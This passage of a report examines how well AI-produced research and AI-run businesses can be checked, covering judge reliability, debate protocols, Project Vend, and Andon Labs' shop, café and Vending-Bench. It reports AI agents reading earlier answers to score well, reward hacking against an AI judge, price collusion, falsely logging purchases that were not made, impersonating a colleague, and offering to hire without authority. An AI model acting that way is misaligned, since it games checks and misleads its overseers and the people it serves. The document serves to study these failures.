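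With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in a world about cause and effect. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every rule in the cause-and-effect world but only two in chemistry. With either model, it found at most three of the five rules in each of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds. Newer models have since replaced both, and scores had risen steeply in the six months before the test, so current models may well do better.

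ARIA's scoring makes the models look better than they are in two ways. It counts only the best of three runs in each world, so a model that succeeds once and fails twice scores the same as one that succeeds every time. It also doesn't penalise wrong rules, so a theory with five correct rules and twenty false ones would get full marks, even though a scientist who received it would have no way of knowing which five were correct.

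In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments. ARIA then isolated the runs from one another so that agents could not copy earlier answers.

### Kosmos and the accuracy of different kinds of statement

Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, analyses data that a scientist gives it. In a run of up to 12 hours, it reads an average of 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. For the paper *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) took 102 statements from three of the system's reports and asked experts to check each one by doing their own analysis or searching the literature. The experts did not see the code or papers that the system had used.

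Evaluators confirmed 85.5% (47 of 55) of Kosmos's statements based on data analysis and 82.1% (23 of 28) of those based on the literature, but only 57.9% (11 of 19) of those that interpreted or combined results. With so few interpretive statements, Kosmos's true accuracy on them could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Still, if Kosmos were equally accurate at data analysis and interpretation, a gap this large would appear in only about one in 50 samples.

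The pattern suggests that accuracy falls as claims become harder to state in a form that a program can check. For example, Kosmos found that nerve cells in a vulnerable part of the mouse brain make less of certain membrane proteins with age. Anyone with the data can recompute this. Kosmos then proposed that losing the proteins exposes a signal that makes immune cells remove the nerve cells. The same trends appeared in another dataset, but other explanations would also fit them, and no program can determine which explanation is right from these measurements alone.

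Poor reasoning may not be the only cause of the low figure. A statement that combines a data analysis with a finding from the literature can be wrong because of an error in either one. If those errors are independent, both parts will be right only about 70% of the time, even before Kosmos draws any conclusion from them. The problem also seems to extend beyond Kosmos. SciConBench, a benchmark from Princeton, tests whether AI agents can reach scientific conclusions from the literature without access to the published answers. Their factual accuracy on it is low.

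Errors also add up over a report. Each discovery Kosmos describes rests on about 25 statements. At the overall accuracy of 79.4%, about five of those would be wrong on average, and the reader wouldn't know which ones.

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, checked whole hypotheses from Kosmos. They asked whether its chosen genes predicted the effects of radiation better than genes picked at random:

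- Kosmos proposed that five DNA-repair genes predict how strongly cells respond to radiation. In the data, 76% of random sets of five genes showed a correlation at least as strong, so this hypothesis failed.
- It proposed that two other genes predict how breast cancer cells respond. One did no better than chance. The other, CDO1, had a correlation that only 0.39% of random genes matched.
- It proposed 12 genes that predict when prostate cancer returns. They ranked patients better than about 98% of random sets, but 37% of random sets showed at least as large an effect on risk, so the result was unclear.

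Nusrat and Nusrat consider CDO1 well supported, but they tested it on the same data that Kosmos analysed, so its correlation could still be due to chance.

### Whether the finding is new and worth having

An audit can confirm every reference, number and method in a paper without showing that its finding is new. A single earlier paper refutes a claim of novelty, but a search that finds nothing may have used the wrong terms or missed an unpublished result. Ding and colleagues surveyed 24 systems and found a reported method for checking novelty for only nine. Checking each paper separately also misses repetition across papers, because a thousand AI-written ideas may all differ from the existing literature and still be variations on a handful of themes.

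Novelty ratings are a poor substitute for testing an idea. Ding and colleagues describe a study in which experts rated an AI's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. When researchers later tested ideas from both, high novelty ratings did not predict good results.

An audit also can't establish that a question was worth asking. Mitchener and colleagues say that their accuracy figures don't show whether Kosmos chose the analyses most likely to produce interesting findings. Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable, and it invents unusual measures that are often sound but hard to interpret. For now, people who know the field judge whether a question is worth asking. Trehan and Chopra asked the researchers whose papers had inspired each idea whether it was good and feasible before the AI began work. Even with that advice, three of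 the four ideas they chose failed.

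## Using human and AI judges where no mechanical check exists

After an audit, someone still has to judge whether a paper's conclusion follows and whether its question was worth asking. People used to do all of this, but research teams and conferences now also use *AI judges*, which are AI models that grade or review outputs. How far an approval can be trusted depends on how often the judge misses faults, which a team can measure if it organises the judging properly.

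### Turning an opinion into a check

Suppose a hospital library has an AI write 1,000 summaries of medical studies and wants reviewers to accept or reject each one.

The reviewers need a written standard. If the library asks whether a summary is "good", each reviewer may interpret the question differently. Asking whether it gives the size of the effect and its uncertainty is much clearer. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave all their AI judges the same criteria, fixed in advance. In the main runs, the judges considered one criterion at a time, so that a good impression on one was less likely to affect the others. Software also shuffled the possible answers, because models can favour an answer for its position in the list.

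Each reviewer should record a verdict before seeing anyone else's. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied panels that discussed a question before answering. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. In diverse panels the opposite happened. Discussion can therefore make verdicts better or worse, and reviewers need a record of the first verdicts to tell which it did.

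To estimate the false acceptance rate, the library can plant errors. It can take 50 summaries that an expert has confirmed, change one fact in each and mix them in with the rest. If a reviewer accepts 10 of the 50, the estimated rate is 20%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 34%. The library should also mix in some confirmed summaries without changes, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would appear to make no mistakes.

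Planted errors cover only the faults someone thought to plant. To find others, a different person regrades a random sample of the real summaries without seeing the original verdicts. The sample has to include accepted summaries, since nobody would otherwise look at them again.

### How many errors AI judges find in papers

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. GPT-5.5 caught the most errors, 71, and Reviewer3, one of the commercial tools, caught the fewest, 30. Litvak cites a similar test across eight subject areas in which the best set-up found 71.6% of the errors.

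Together, the systems caught 93 errors. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the preregistration details and the statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion. A careful reader would ask whether the researchers had tried other measures and left them out, but no system flagged this. A missing sentence is harder to notice than a wrong one, so a standard that lists what every paper must contain would help.

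These figures come from errors that Litvak and Claude invented, and real errors may be easier or harder to find. SPOT, a 2025 benchmark, instead used 91 real errors from 83 published papers, each error serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, the paper that introduced SPOT, reports that the best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them. Only 6.1% of the problems o3 raised matched a known error, and the other models scored close to zero.

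Newer models have scored much higher. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on the 29 SPOT errors that concern equations or proofs in mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) in a single attempt. Google's tool, which divides a paper into parts and has the same model study each part at length, found 26 (89.7%). Neither figure is directly comparable with the 21.1%, because these errors are only a subset and the grading differed. The new AI grader accepted any equivalent description of an error, while the original grader required particular keywords. A person checked every decision the new grader made. The models may also have seen some of the published corrections in training.

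A judge that finds a large share of errors is less useful if it also raises many false alarms. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten possible problems each time it reads a paper, with a 10% chance that the list includes the one critical error. After ten readings, somebody has to sort through about 100 supposed problems to find, on average, one real one. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports a test of AI verifiers on mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected them. After eight readings, the verifiers had still missed about 40% of the known errors and had raised several other alarms per paper, though some of those may have been real errors that nobody had recorded.

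Google also offered its tool to authors before they submitted papers to two computer science conferences. At ICML, a machine-learning conference, 35.4% of the authors who answered a survey said the tool had found gaps in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. But only 64.8% said its comments were mostly or entirely factual, and the figure was 55.8% at STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science. Authors can use such a tool well because they know their paper and can quickly dismiss bad comments. An editor who rejected papers based only on the tool's comments would reject some good ones.

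### When "uncertain" looks like accuracy

A judge can avoid false acceptances by hardly ever accepting anything. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a benchmark presented at ICML in 2026, tested systems in which AI agents propose scientific claims, criticise them and try to refute them. The aim was to lower the *false discovery rate*, the share of accepted claims that are false. The tests covered biomedical claims, simulated statistical experiments and judgements of novelty. The systems often answered "uncertain", and they rejected or left undecided many more true claims. In many conditions they accepted nothing, so the false discovery rate was undefined.

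Suppose half of 100 claims are true. One system accepts 45 true claims and 5 false ones, so its false discovery rate is 10%. Another accepts 2 true claims and calls the other 98 uncertain. Its false discovery rate is 0%, but it has missed 48 of the 50 true claims. Comparing the two therefore also requires knowing how many claims each system decided and how many true ones it accepted. "Uncertain" can be the right answer, but a person then has to check the claim, and the second system leaves 98 claims to check.

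Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious, while GPT-5.4 called nearly every claim valid and had a false discovery rate of 75%. A judge that accepts everything has a false discovery rate equal to the share of false claims it receives, so its verdicts add no information. Repeatedly refining their own work raised the false discovery rate of all five models tested. Newer models may behave differently, so teams have reason to repeat the measurement whenever they change models.

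### Why agreement may mean little

Suppose two judges each miss 20% of errors, and a team accepts an output only if both approve it. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 20% of 20%, or 4 errors in every 100. If they miss exactly the same errors, 20 in every 100 get through.

Two independent judges work better together than two with identical blind spots, but they agree less often. Out of 100 wrong outputs, the independent judges both catch 64, both miss 4 and disagree about the other 32, while the judges with identical blind spots agree about all 100. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't show that judges are accurate. To check their accuracy, the team has to count how many planted errors both judges miss.

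AI judges make many of the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

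The models in that comparison are old, but Rao and Callison-Burch found the same problem in September and October 2026. They compared language models with two "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted answer. Both kinds of model graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already graded. When the decision model Jev was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer. If the errors were independent, about 50% would have. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Some of these "errors" may only reflect grading conventions that the models had not been given. Even so, a second AI judge would have done little to correct the first.

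Using more judges may not help. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

Combining Litvak's systems did help a lot, because an error counted as caught if any one of them reported it, whereas a jury that votes can outvote the one judge who is right. But this method also keeps every false alarm. The 11 systems in Litvak's results wrote about 3,600 comments on ten papers, with much overlap, and Litvak did not measure how many were wrong. The systems also tended to miss the same errors. All 11 missed seven in 100 errors, compared with about one in 6,500 if each had missed errors independently at its individual rate.

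### Debate between AI systems

Another weakness of AI judges, Kim and colleagues point out, is that they mark a wrong answer as right if they would have given it themselves, and can't reward a correct answer to a question they get wrong. This makes it hard for a weaker judge, human or AI, to check a stronger system. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* as a solution, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and the judge decides which one won.

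A result from complexity theory, the study of how much work it takes to solve problems, motivates the idea. In a game without draws that lasts 20 moves, with ten options at each move, a judge would have to consider 10²⁰ possible games to find out by brute force whether the first player can always win. Instead, the judge can follow the 20 moves of a single game between two perfect debaters. The debater who claims that the first player can always win plays first, and will win if the claim is true and lose if it is false.

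Irving and colleagues proved that if the debaters have unlimited ability, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle every problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge needs to inspect very little of the debate. The number of bits inspected grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, so squaring the size only doubles that number.

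*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate between two AIs might help a person check a large change to a program. The AI that wrote the change defends it, and another AI claims that one function returns a wrong value. They trace the function step by step until they disagree only about which version of a software library is installed. A person can check that in a moment without understanding the rest of the code.

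The theorem assumes that the judge makes no mistakes about the last narrow question and that the debaters are far more powerful than any real AI. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of such problems.

Debate can also fail when the debaters have limited ability, because an argument may contain a flaw that neither of them can feasibly find. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls this an *obfuscated argument*. For example, a dishonest debater might split a false claim into 1,000 difficult steps, at least one of them wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to say which step fails, and it loses if the rules require it to name the step. Such arguments arose unplanned in early experiments with human debaters.

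One remedy, *doubly-efficient debate*, requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. An honest debater can then win with a feasible amount of work, but the debate can no longer focus on a small part of a long, unwritten argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose *prover-estimator debate*. The prover divides its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If the prover's argument has a flaw that neither side can locate, the prover can't show that any particular probability is wrong, so the estimator wins. The estimator needs only about as much computing power as the prover.

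This protocol can reject correct arguments. If a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps and the estimator gives each a 99% chance of being true, the conclusion has only a 37% chance. An honest prover therefore has to find an argument that still holds if the probabilities change slightly, such as one backed by many overlapping tests. The protocol's proof had to be corrected because an earlier version defined this condition wrongly and had an error in its main theorem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) continues the research on protocols.

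### What happened when people and AI systems judged debates

Carro and colleagues tested debate on 507 people, using questions about little-known scientific and technical developments that each had one true and one false answer. The share of judges who chose the true answer rose from 41.3% before reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 to 57.6% afterwards. The starting figure was below the 50% expected from guessing partly because, by design, about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Hearing a single AI argue for one answer did not help. A panel vote weighted by confidence was 65.3% accurate. Even after a debate, someone who accepted the judges' verdicts would often be wrong.

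*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate worked better than a single advocate, this time for claims about COVID-19. People's confidence matched the facts better after a debate, whereas a single advocate made many of them more confident in a wrong answer.

The results for AI judges are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain some of the variation. In its experiments, one model solved programming problems or puzzles, a critic commented on the answer and a weaker model judged it. The critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked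 the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect, so a single critique gives most of the benefit with less computation.

Debate can also protect a judge whose verdicts train another AI. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker AI judge approved its answer. The model soon learned to get wrong answers approved, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic to the training kept the judge accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when rewards were based on the correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts. But the critic also learned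 to exploit the judge. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, until the researchers limited critiques to 150 words.

Similar tricks can sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to frame everything after it. Overall, these methods moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

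### Human judges under pressure

Human reviewers also have far more to read. STOC received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 conferences, and lists 1,665 submissions for 2027. That is almost 17 papers for each of the 99 members of its programme committee, even if only one member reads each paper. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that the effort of writing a plausible paper used to keep out many poor ones. AI has removed most of that effort, but every reader still has to check the paper. Some reviewers now give this work to AI too. Jayaram and colleagues cite an estimate that AI fully wrote 21% of the reviews for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, against its rules. An editor may therefore believe that three people reviewed a paper when the same model wrote two of the reviews.

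STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027, STOC therefore limits each author to five submissions, names the authors and publishes every submission. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it. An author must also explain each paper in a 20- to 30-minute video, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

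A good talk is evidence that the author understands the work, but not that the proof is right, because people can explain a wrong proof clearly. The rule may also exclude correct results that nobody understands yet. According to Maier, Alpöge has not yet mastered large parts of his own Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so he might have struggled to make such a video. STOC describes the rules as experiments and will announce its decisions in February 2027, so nobody knows yet how well the rules work.

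An AI that can explain its own work may persuade a human judge that the work is correct when it isn't. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with elite debaters, including four world champions, in written conversations about British policy. The AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. Measured against a neutral conversation, they also raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers. After five to ten months, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

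The AI systems persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims quickly, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People could barely tell when their partner was making things up. The conversations were about policy and charity rather than research, but a reviewer who lets an AI defend its work in a chat is in a similar position, and may approve the work because the defence was long and full of unchecked claims.

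When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A reviewer can set similar limits by judging the work before reading any defence of it, then allowing a short written reply and checking the reply's main claims against their sources. If the reviewer also wants an AI critic, Elasky and colleagues' results suggest first testing whether it recognises errors better than the reviewer does.

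## Trials of AI systems running businesses

A direct way to test whether an AI can make business decisions is to have it run a business. Since 2025 several organisations have done this, mostly with vending machines and small shops. Profit is weak evidence of good decisions, since it also depends on luck and help from people, but the trials produced detailed accounts of what the AI did.

### Project Vend

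In the spring of 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for paying. According to its instructions, the model owned the business, should make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, the office chat system. It could also email Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and played the wholesaler without telling the model.

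The shop lost money. The model, nicknamed Claudius, was good at finding suppliers for unusual products and refused to sell dangerous ones. But when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. After an employee jokingly requested a tungsten cube, metal cubes became popular, and Claudius sold them for less than it had paid. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

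On 31 March Claudius reported a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It returned to normal only after inventing a meeting in which security staff explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused this.

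Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report, published in December 2025, describes the trial after the company changed Claudius's setup. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and later on Sonnet 4.5. It had a database of customers and orders, could always see what it had paid for an item, and could collect payment before ordering. When someone asked for a new product, it had to research the price and delivery time before answering. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

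Anthropic considers the compulsory research one of the most useful changes. But over the same months it also replaced the model, the tools and the instructions, and its employees were growing tired of asking for discounts. Anthropic had no unchanged shop for comparison, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. A person still had to approve every purchase.

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager called Seymour Cash, which set targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently, but this probably did not help. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Cash approved about eight of every nine requests. In one message, Cash calculated the gap between revenue of $2,649.20 and a target of $15,000 as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic says they had many of the same blind spots.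 An agent that only designed and ordered merchandise was more useful, perhaps because its job was clearly separate.

Some of the worst decisions would not have shown up in the accounts. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge against thieves, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the offer was below California's minimum wage. When Anthropic and Andon Labs put a machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, reporters talked the agent into giving products away and buying a PlayStation and a live fish, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

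### A shop in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop that sells books, candles, prints and games. The company signed a three-year lease and gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a company card and the task of making a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices, opening hours and staff, and monitors the shop through security cameras. It runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

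People do the physical work and sometimes overrule the AI. Luna's original plan had no price tags, so customers would have had to phone it to ask for prices. Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, a German article based on reporting by *Der Spiegel*, that staff put prices on the goods anyway. In Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), employee Felix Carson says he almost runs the shop himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. He received repeated requests from Luna to pick up a loose coaster that was really an electrical cover in the floor. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when staff need time off.

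After about four months, just under $62,000 of the $100,000 remained. Schäfer reports revenue of about $25,000 from 800 products and AI costs of about $26,000, an average of $31.25 in revenue and $32.50 in AI costs per product sold. If half of the revenue were left after paying for the goods, the shop would have to sell more than twice as much to cover its AI costs, before wages or rent. Some of Luna's decisions probably added to the loss, such as asking $48 for a book with a printed price of $25. But part of the loss comes from the price of computing, so a cheaper model could reduce it even if its decisions were no better.

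In August Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed a worker for the first time. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan's account shows that people played a large part in the decision. Luna had given warnings and arranged extra training, but it had lost track of an attendance policy it wrote months earlier. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs is the legal employer of the staff and guarantees their pay.

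### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened in April 2026, managed by an AI agent called Mona, which at first ran on Google's Gemini. According to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), Mona arranged the electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also hired sensibly, choosing a man with four years' experience of making coffee from the roughly 30 people who answered its advertisement, some of whom had doctorates.

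Mona was much worse at routine ordering. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins, and it ordered too much bread on some days and ordered it too late on others. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café with no stove. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". According to Andon Labs, these mistakes happened because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and Mona could no longer take old orders into account once they had dropped out of that text.

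In June a reporter found that Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5 to compare how the two ran the café. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), Mona now checked supplies down to the box but still had not ordered any cinnamon buns. It had booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and had arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when nobody was there to let the driver in. A screen in the café showed that 18,486 kronor remained of the 300,000 (about $28,000) Mona had started with in March. Much of the early spending went on one-off setup costs, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026), so the fall in cash overstates what the café loses in an ordinary month.

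By autumn, setup costs could no longer explain the café's poor results. On most days in November it recorded fewer than ten purchases, and on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). In its first two weeks, the café had attracted an estimated 50 to 80 customers a day, according to *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (Qahwa World, 2026). Many of those early visitors probably came to see a café run by an AI and had no reason to return.

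### "I don't actually think humans can do much better"

Lukas Petersson, co-founder and chief executive of Andon Labs, commented in June 2026 on the vending machine in Anthropic's office, which had been operating for a year. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also reports his view that shops and cafés are messier and that AI does best in simple businesses.

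Petersson has a commercial interest in the answer. Andon Labs' main customers are AI companies that want to know how well their models work alone, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*. In September 2026 the company also began offering its own software, Pion, to anyone who wants AI agents to run an organisation. Andon Labs publishes the losses of its San Francisco shop, which are poor advertising for Pion, so Barmann (2026) goes too far in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee* in seeing no clear purpose for the shop except to market the company. Still, publicity brings in visitors, so even the shop's sales figures are weak evidence of what an ordinary shop with the same manager would earn.

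Anthropic's figures up to December 2025 support Petersson's claim about the vending machine to the extent that losses became rare. They don't show that people could hardly do better, because nobody ran a similar machine in the same office with a human manager. Independent reporting on the shop and the café gives no reason to extend the claim to them. When a reporter for the news site SFGate visited the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon, there were no other customers. Buying a single drink required a phone call with Luna, which first heard "Olipop" as "lollipop".

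In Fortune magazine's own test, about 25 of its journalists asked an Andon Labs agent to buy supplies for a conference. The agent refused to buy firearms and was not fooled by a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But when dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and noted that it had bought things when it hadn't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods only just arrived in time. Reading the agent's notes would not have revealed the missing orders, but comparing them with suppliers' receipts would have.

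### A simulated year with a vending machine

Because a real shop takes months to produce one result, Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation, Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, suppliers may try to cheat the agent, deliveries may fail and customers may demand refunds. Each model's score is the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs.

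Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000. This figure is calculated rather than taken from a person's play. It assumes that the player negotiates suppliers down to half price, uses the first 60 days of sales to work out what to stock, and then makes $206 a day for 302 days. According to Epoch AI, even the best models earn only a small fraction of the estimate. If the estimate is right, models still have a lot of room to improve at running even a vending machine. That is hard to reconcile with Petersson's remark, although the simulated machine and the one in Anthropic's office are different businesses.

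In another version of the test, several agents run competing vending machines and can email one another. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) reported on a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. The agents began to coordinate their prices once they learned they would compete on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

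Both moves make sense for an agent that counts only its own money, because it gains from a deal on prices and gains more by breaking the deal while the other agent keeps it. Suppose two machines sell the same drink, which costs them $1 each, and 100 customers each buy one from the cheaper machine, or split evenly if the prices are equal. If both machines charge $3, each makes a $100 profit. If one cuts its price to $2.50, it gets all the customers and makes $150, while the other makes nothing. If competition then drives both prices down to $1.50, each makes only $25.

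Andon Labs' post *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* covers five runs in which Claude Fable 5 competed against earlier models. US law forbids competitors to agree on prices, but the benchmark's score doesn't reflect whether they do. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never accepted them. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning: "It's technically collusion, which is risky, but the payoff could be significant." It still finished behind both other models, so the score and the agent's conduct need separate checks. Five runs can show that a model sometimes proposes collusion, but they are too few to estimate how often it would do so in a real market, especially if it suspected during the runs that the customers were simulated.

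### Office tasks and a chief executive's game

In 2024 Frank Xu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested agents on office work instead of running a shop. They built TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm with internal websites, files and co-workers played by AI. Agents received 175 tasks in programming, project management, finance and personnel, and checkpoints determined whether they had finished each one. The best agent at first completed 24% of the tasks, and one with a newer model later completed 30%. One agent could not find the colleague it needed on the firm's chat system, so it renamed another user with that colleague's name. Current models would surely complete far more tasks, but it is much easier to check whether an agent has finished separate tasks than whether it has chosen the right tasks for the firm.

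In a study described in *Harvard Business Review* in 2024, Hamza Mudassir and colleagues had GPT-4o and 344 students and bank executives each run a car company in a computer game. A simulated board could dismiss players who did badly. GPT-4o beat the best human players on most measures, including profit, but the board dismissed it sooner than the best students because it coped poorly with sudden shocks such as a collapse in demand. Its average results over the good years would not have shown this weakness.

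The trials differ in what they counted and in how often anyone repeated them.

| Trial | Number of runs | Measured | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | One shop for about a month | The shop's net value | What a human shopkeeper would have earned |
| Project Vend, phase two | One business in three cities, with a changing set-up | Profit, discounts, refunds | The effect of each change, and whether deals were legal |
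| Andon Market | One shop | Cash, sales, AI costs | Demand without the publicity |
| Andon Café | One café, with two models in turn | Cash, sales, AI costs | Demand without the publicity, and regular customers' trust |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Five simulated years per model | Final cash | Legality, and harm to customers |
| TheAgentCompany | 175 tasks | Tasks completed | Whether the firm would prosper |
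| Car company game | 344 people and one AI model | Profit, market share, time until dismissal | Effects on real staff, customers or regulators |

### From a small shop to a large organisation

The trials suggest that AI agents running small shops can find suppliers, set prices, advertise jobs, interview applicants and deal with most customers. With well-designed tools and a person approving purchases, one agent ran office vending machines with few losing weeks. The shop and the café have not made a profit, but there is only one of each, and new cafés with human managers often lose money in their first months too. To find out whether the AI managers are to blame, Andon Labs would need to randomly assign AI or human managers to several similar shops.

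Lichtenberg reports that Petersson expects AI to be able to run a business like Walmart in about two years and health care in about five. He may be right, but trials with one fridge or one café are poor evidence for his forecast. An agent that lost track of a few dozen requests from journalists would face thousands of requests at once in a large retailer. Dividing the work among many agents might help, as the separate merchandise agent did for Anthropic, but agents built on one model can all make the same mistake, and each may leave a problem for the others to handle.

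Mistakes in a large organisation can also take longer to discover and cost more. A shop that orders the wrong drink finds out within a week and loses a few dollars, while a retailer that builds warehouses in the wrong country may take years to find out and lose billions. Andon Labs could let Luna make mistakes because it had limited the loss in advance and remained responsible for the lease and the staff, whereas a large organisation has no such owner to bear the consequences.

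Petersson suggests that large companies build a "shadow copy" of themselves, in which an AI makes all the decisions alongside the managers, to see where the AI fails. A large company would learn more from this than from another café trial, because the AI would face the company's own problems with the same information as its managers. The shadow copy would expose plain errors, such as an order for a product that the company doesn't sell. But where the AI and the managers make different reasonable choices, the company will carry out only the managers' choice, so it won't learn how the AI's would have turned out.

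## Judging organisational decisions whose right answer is never revealed

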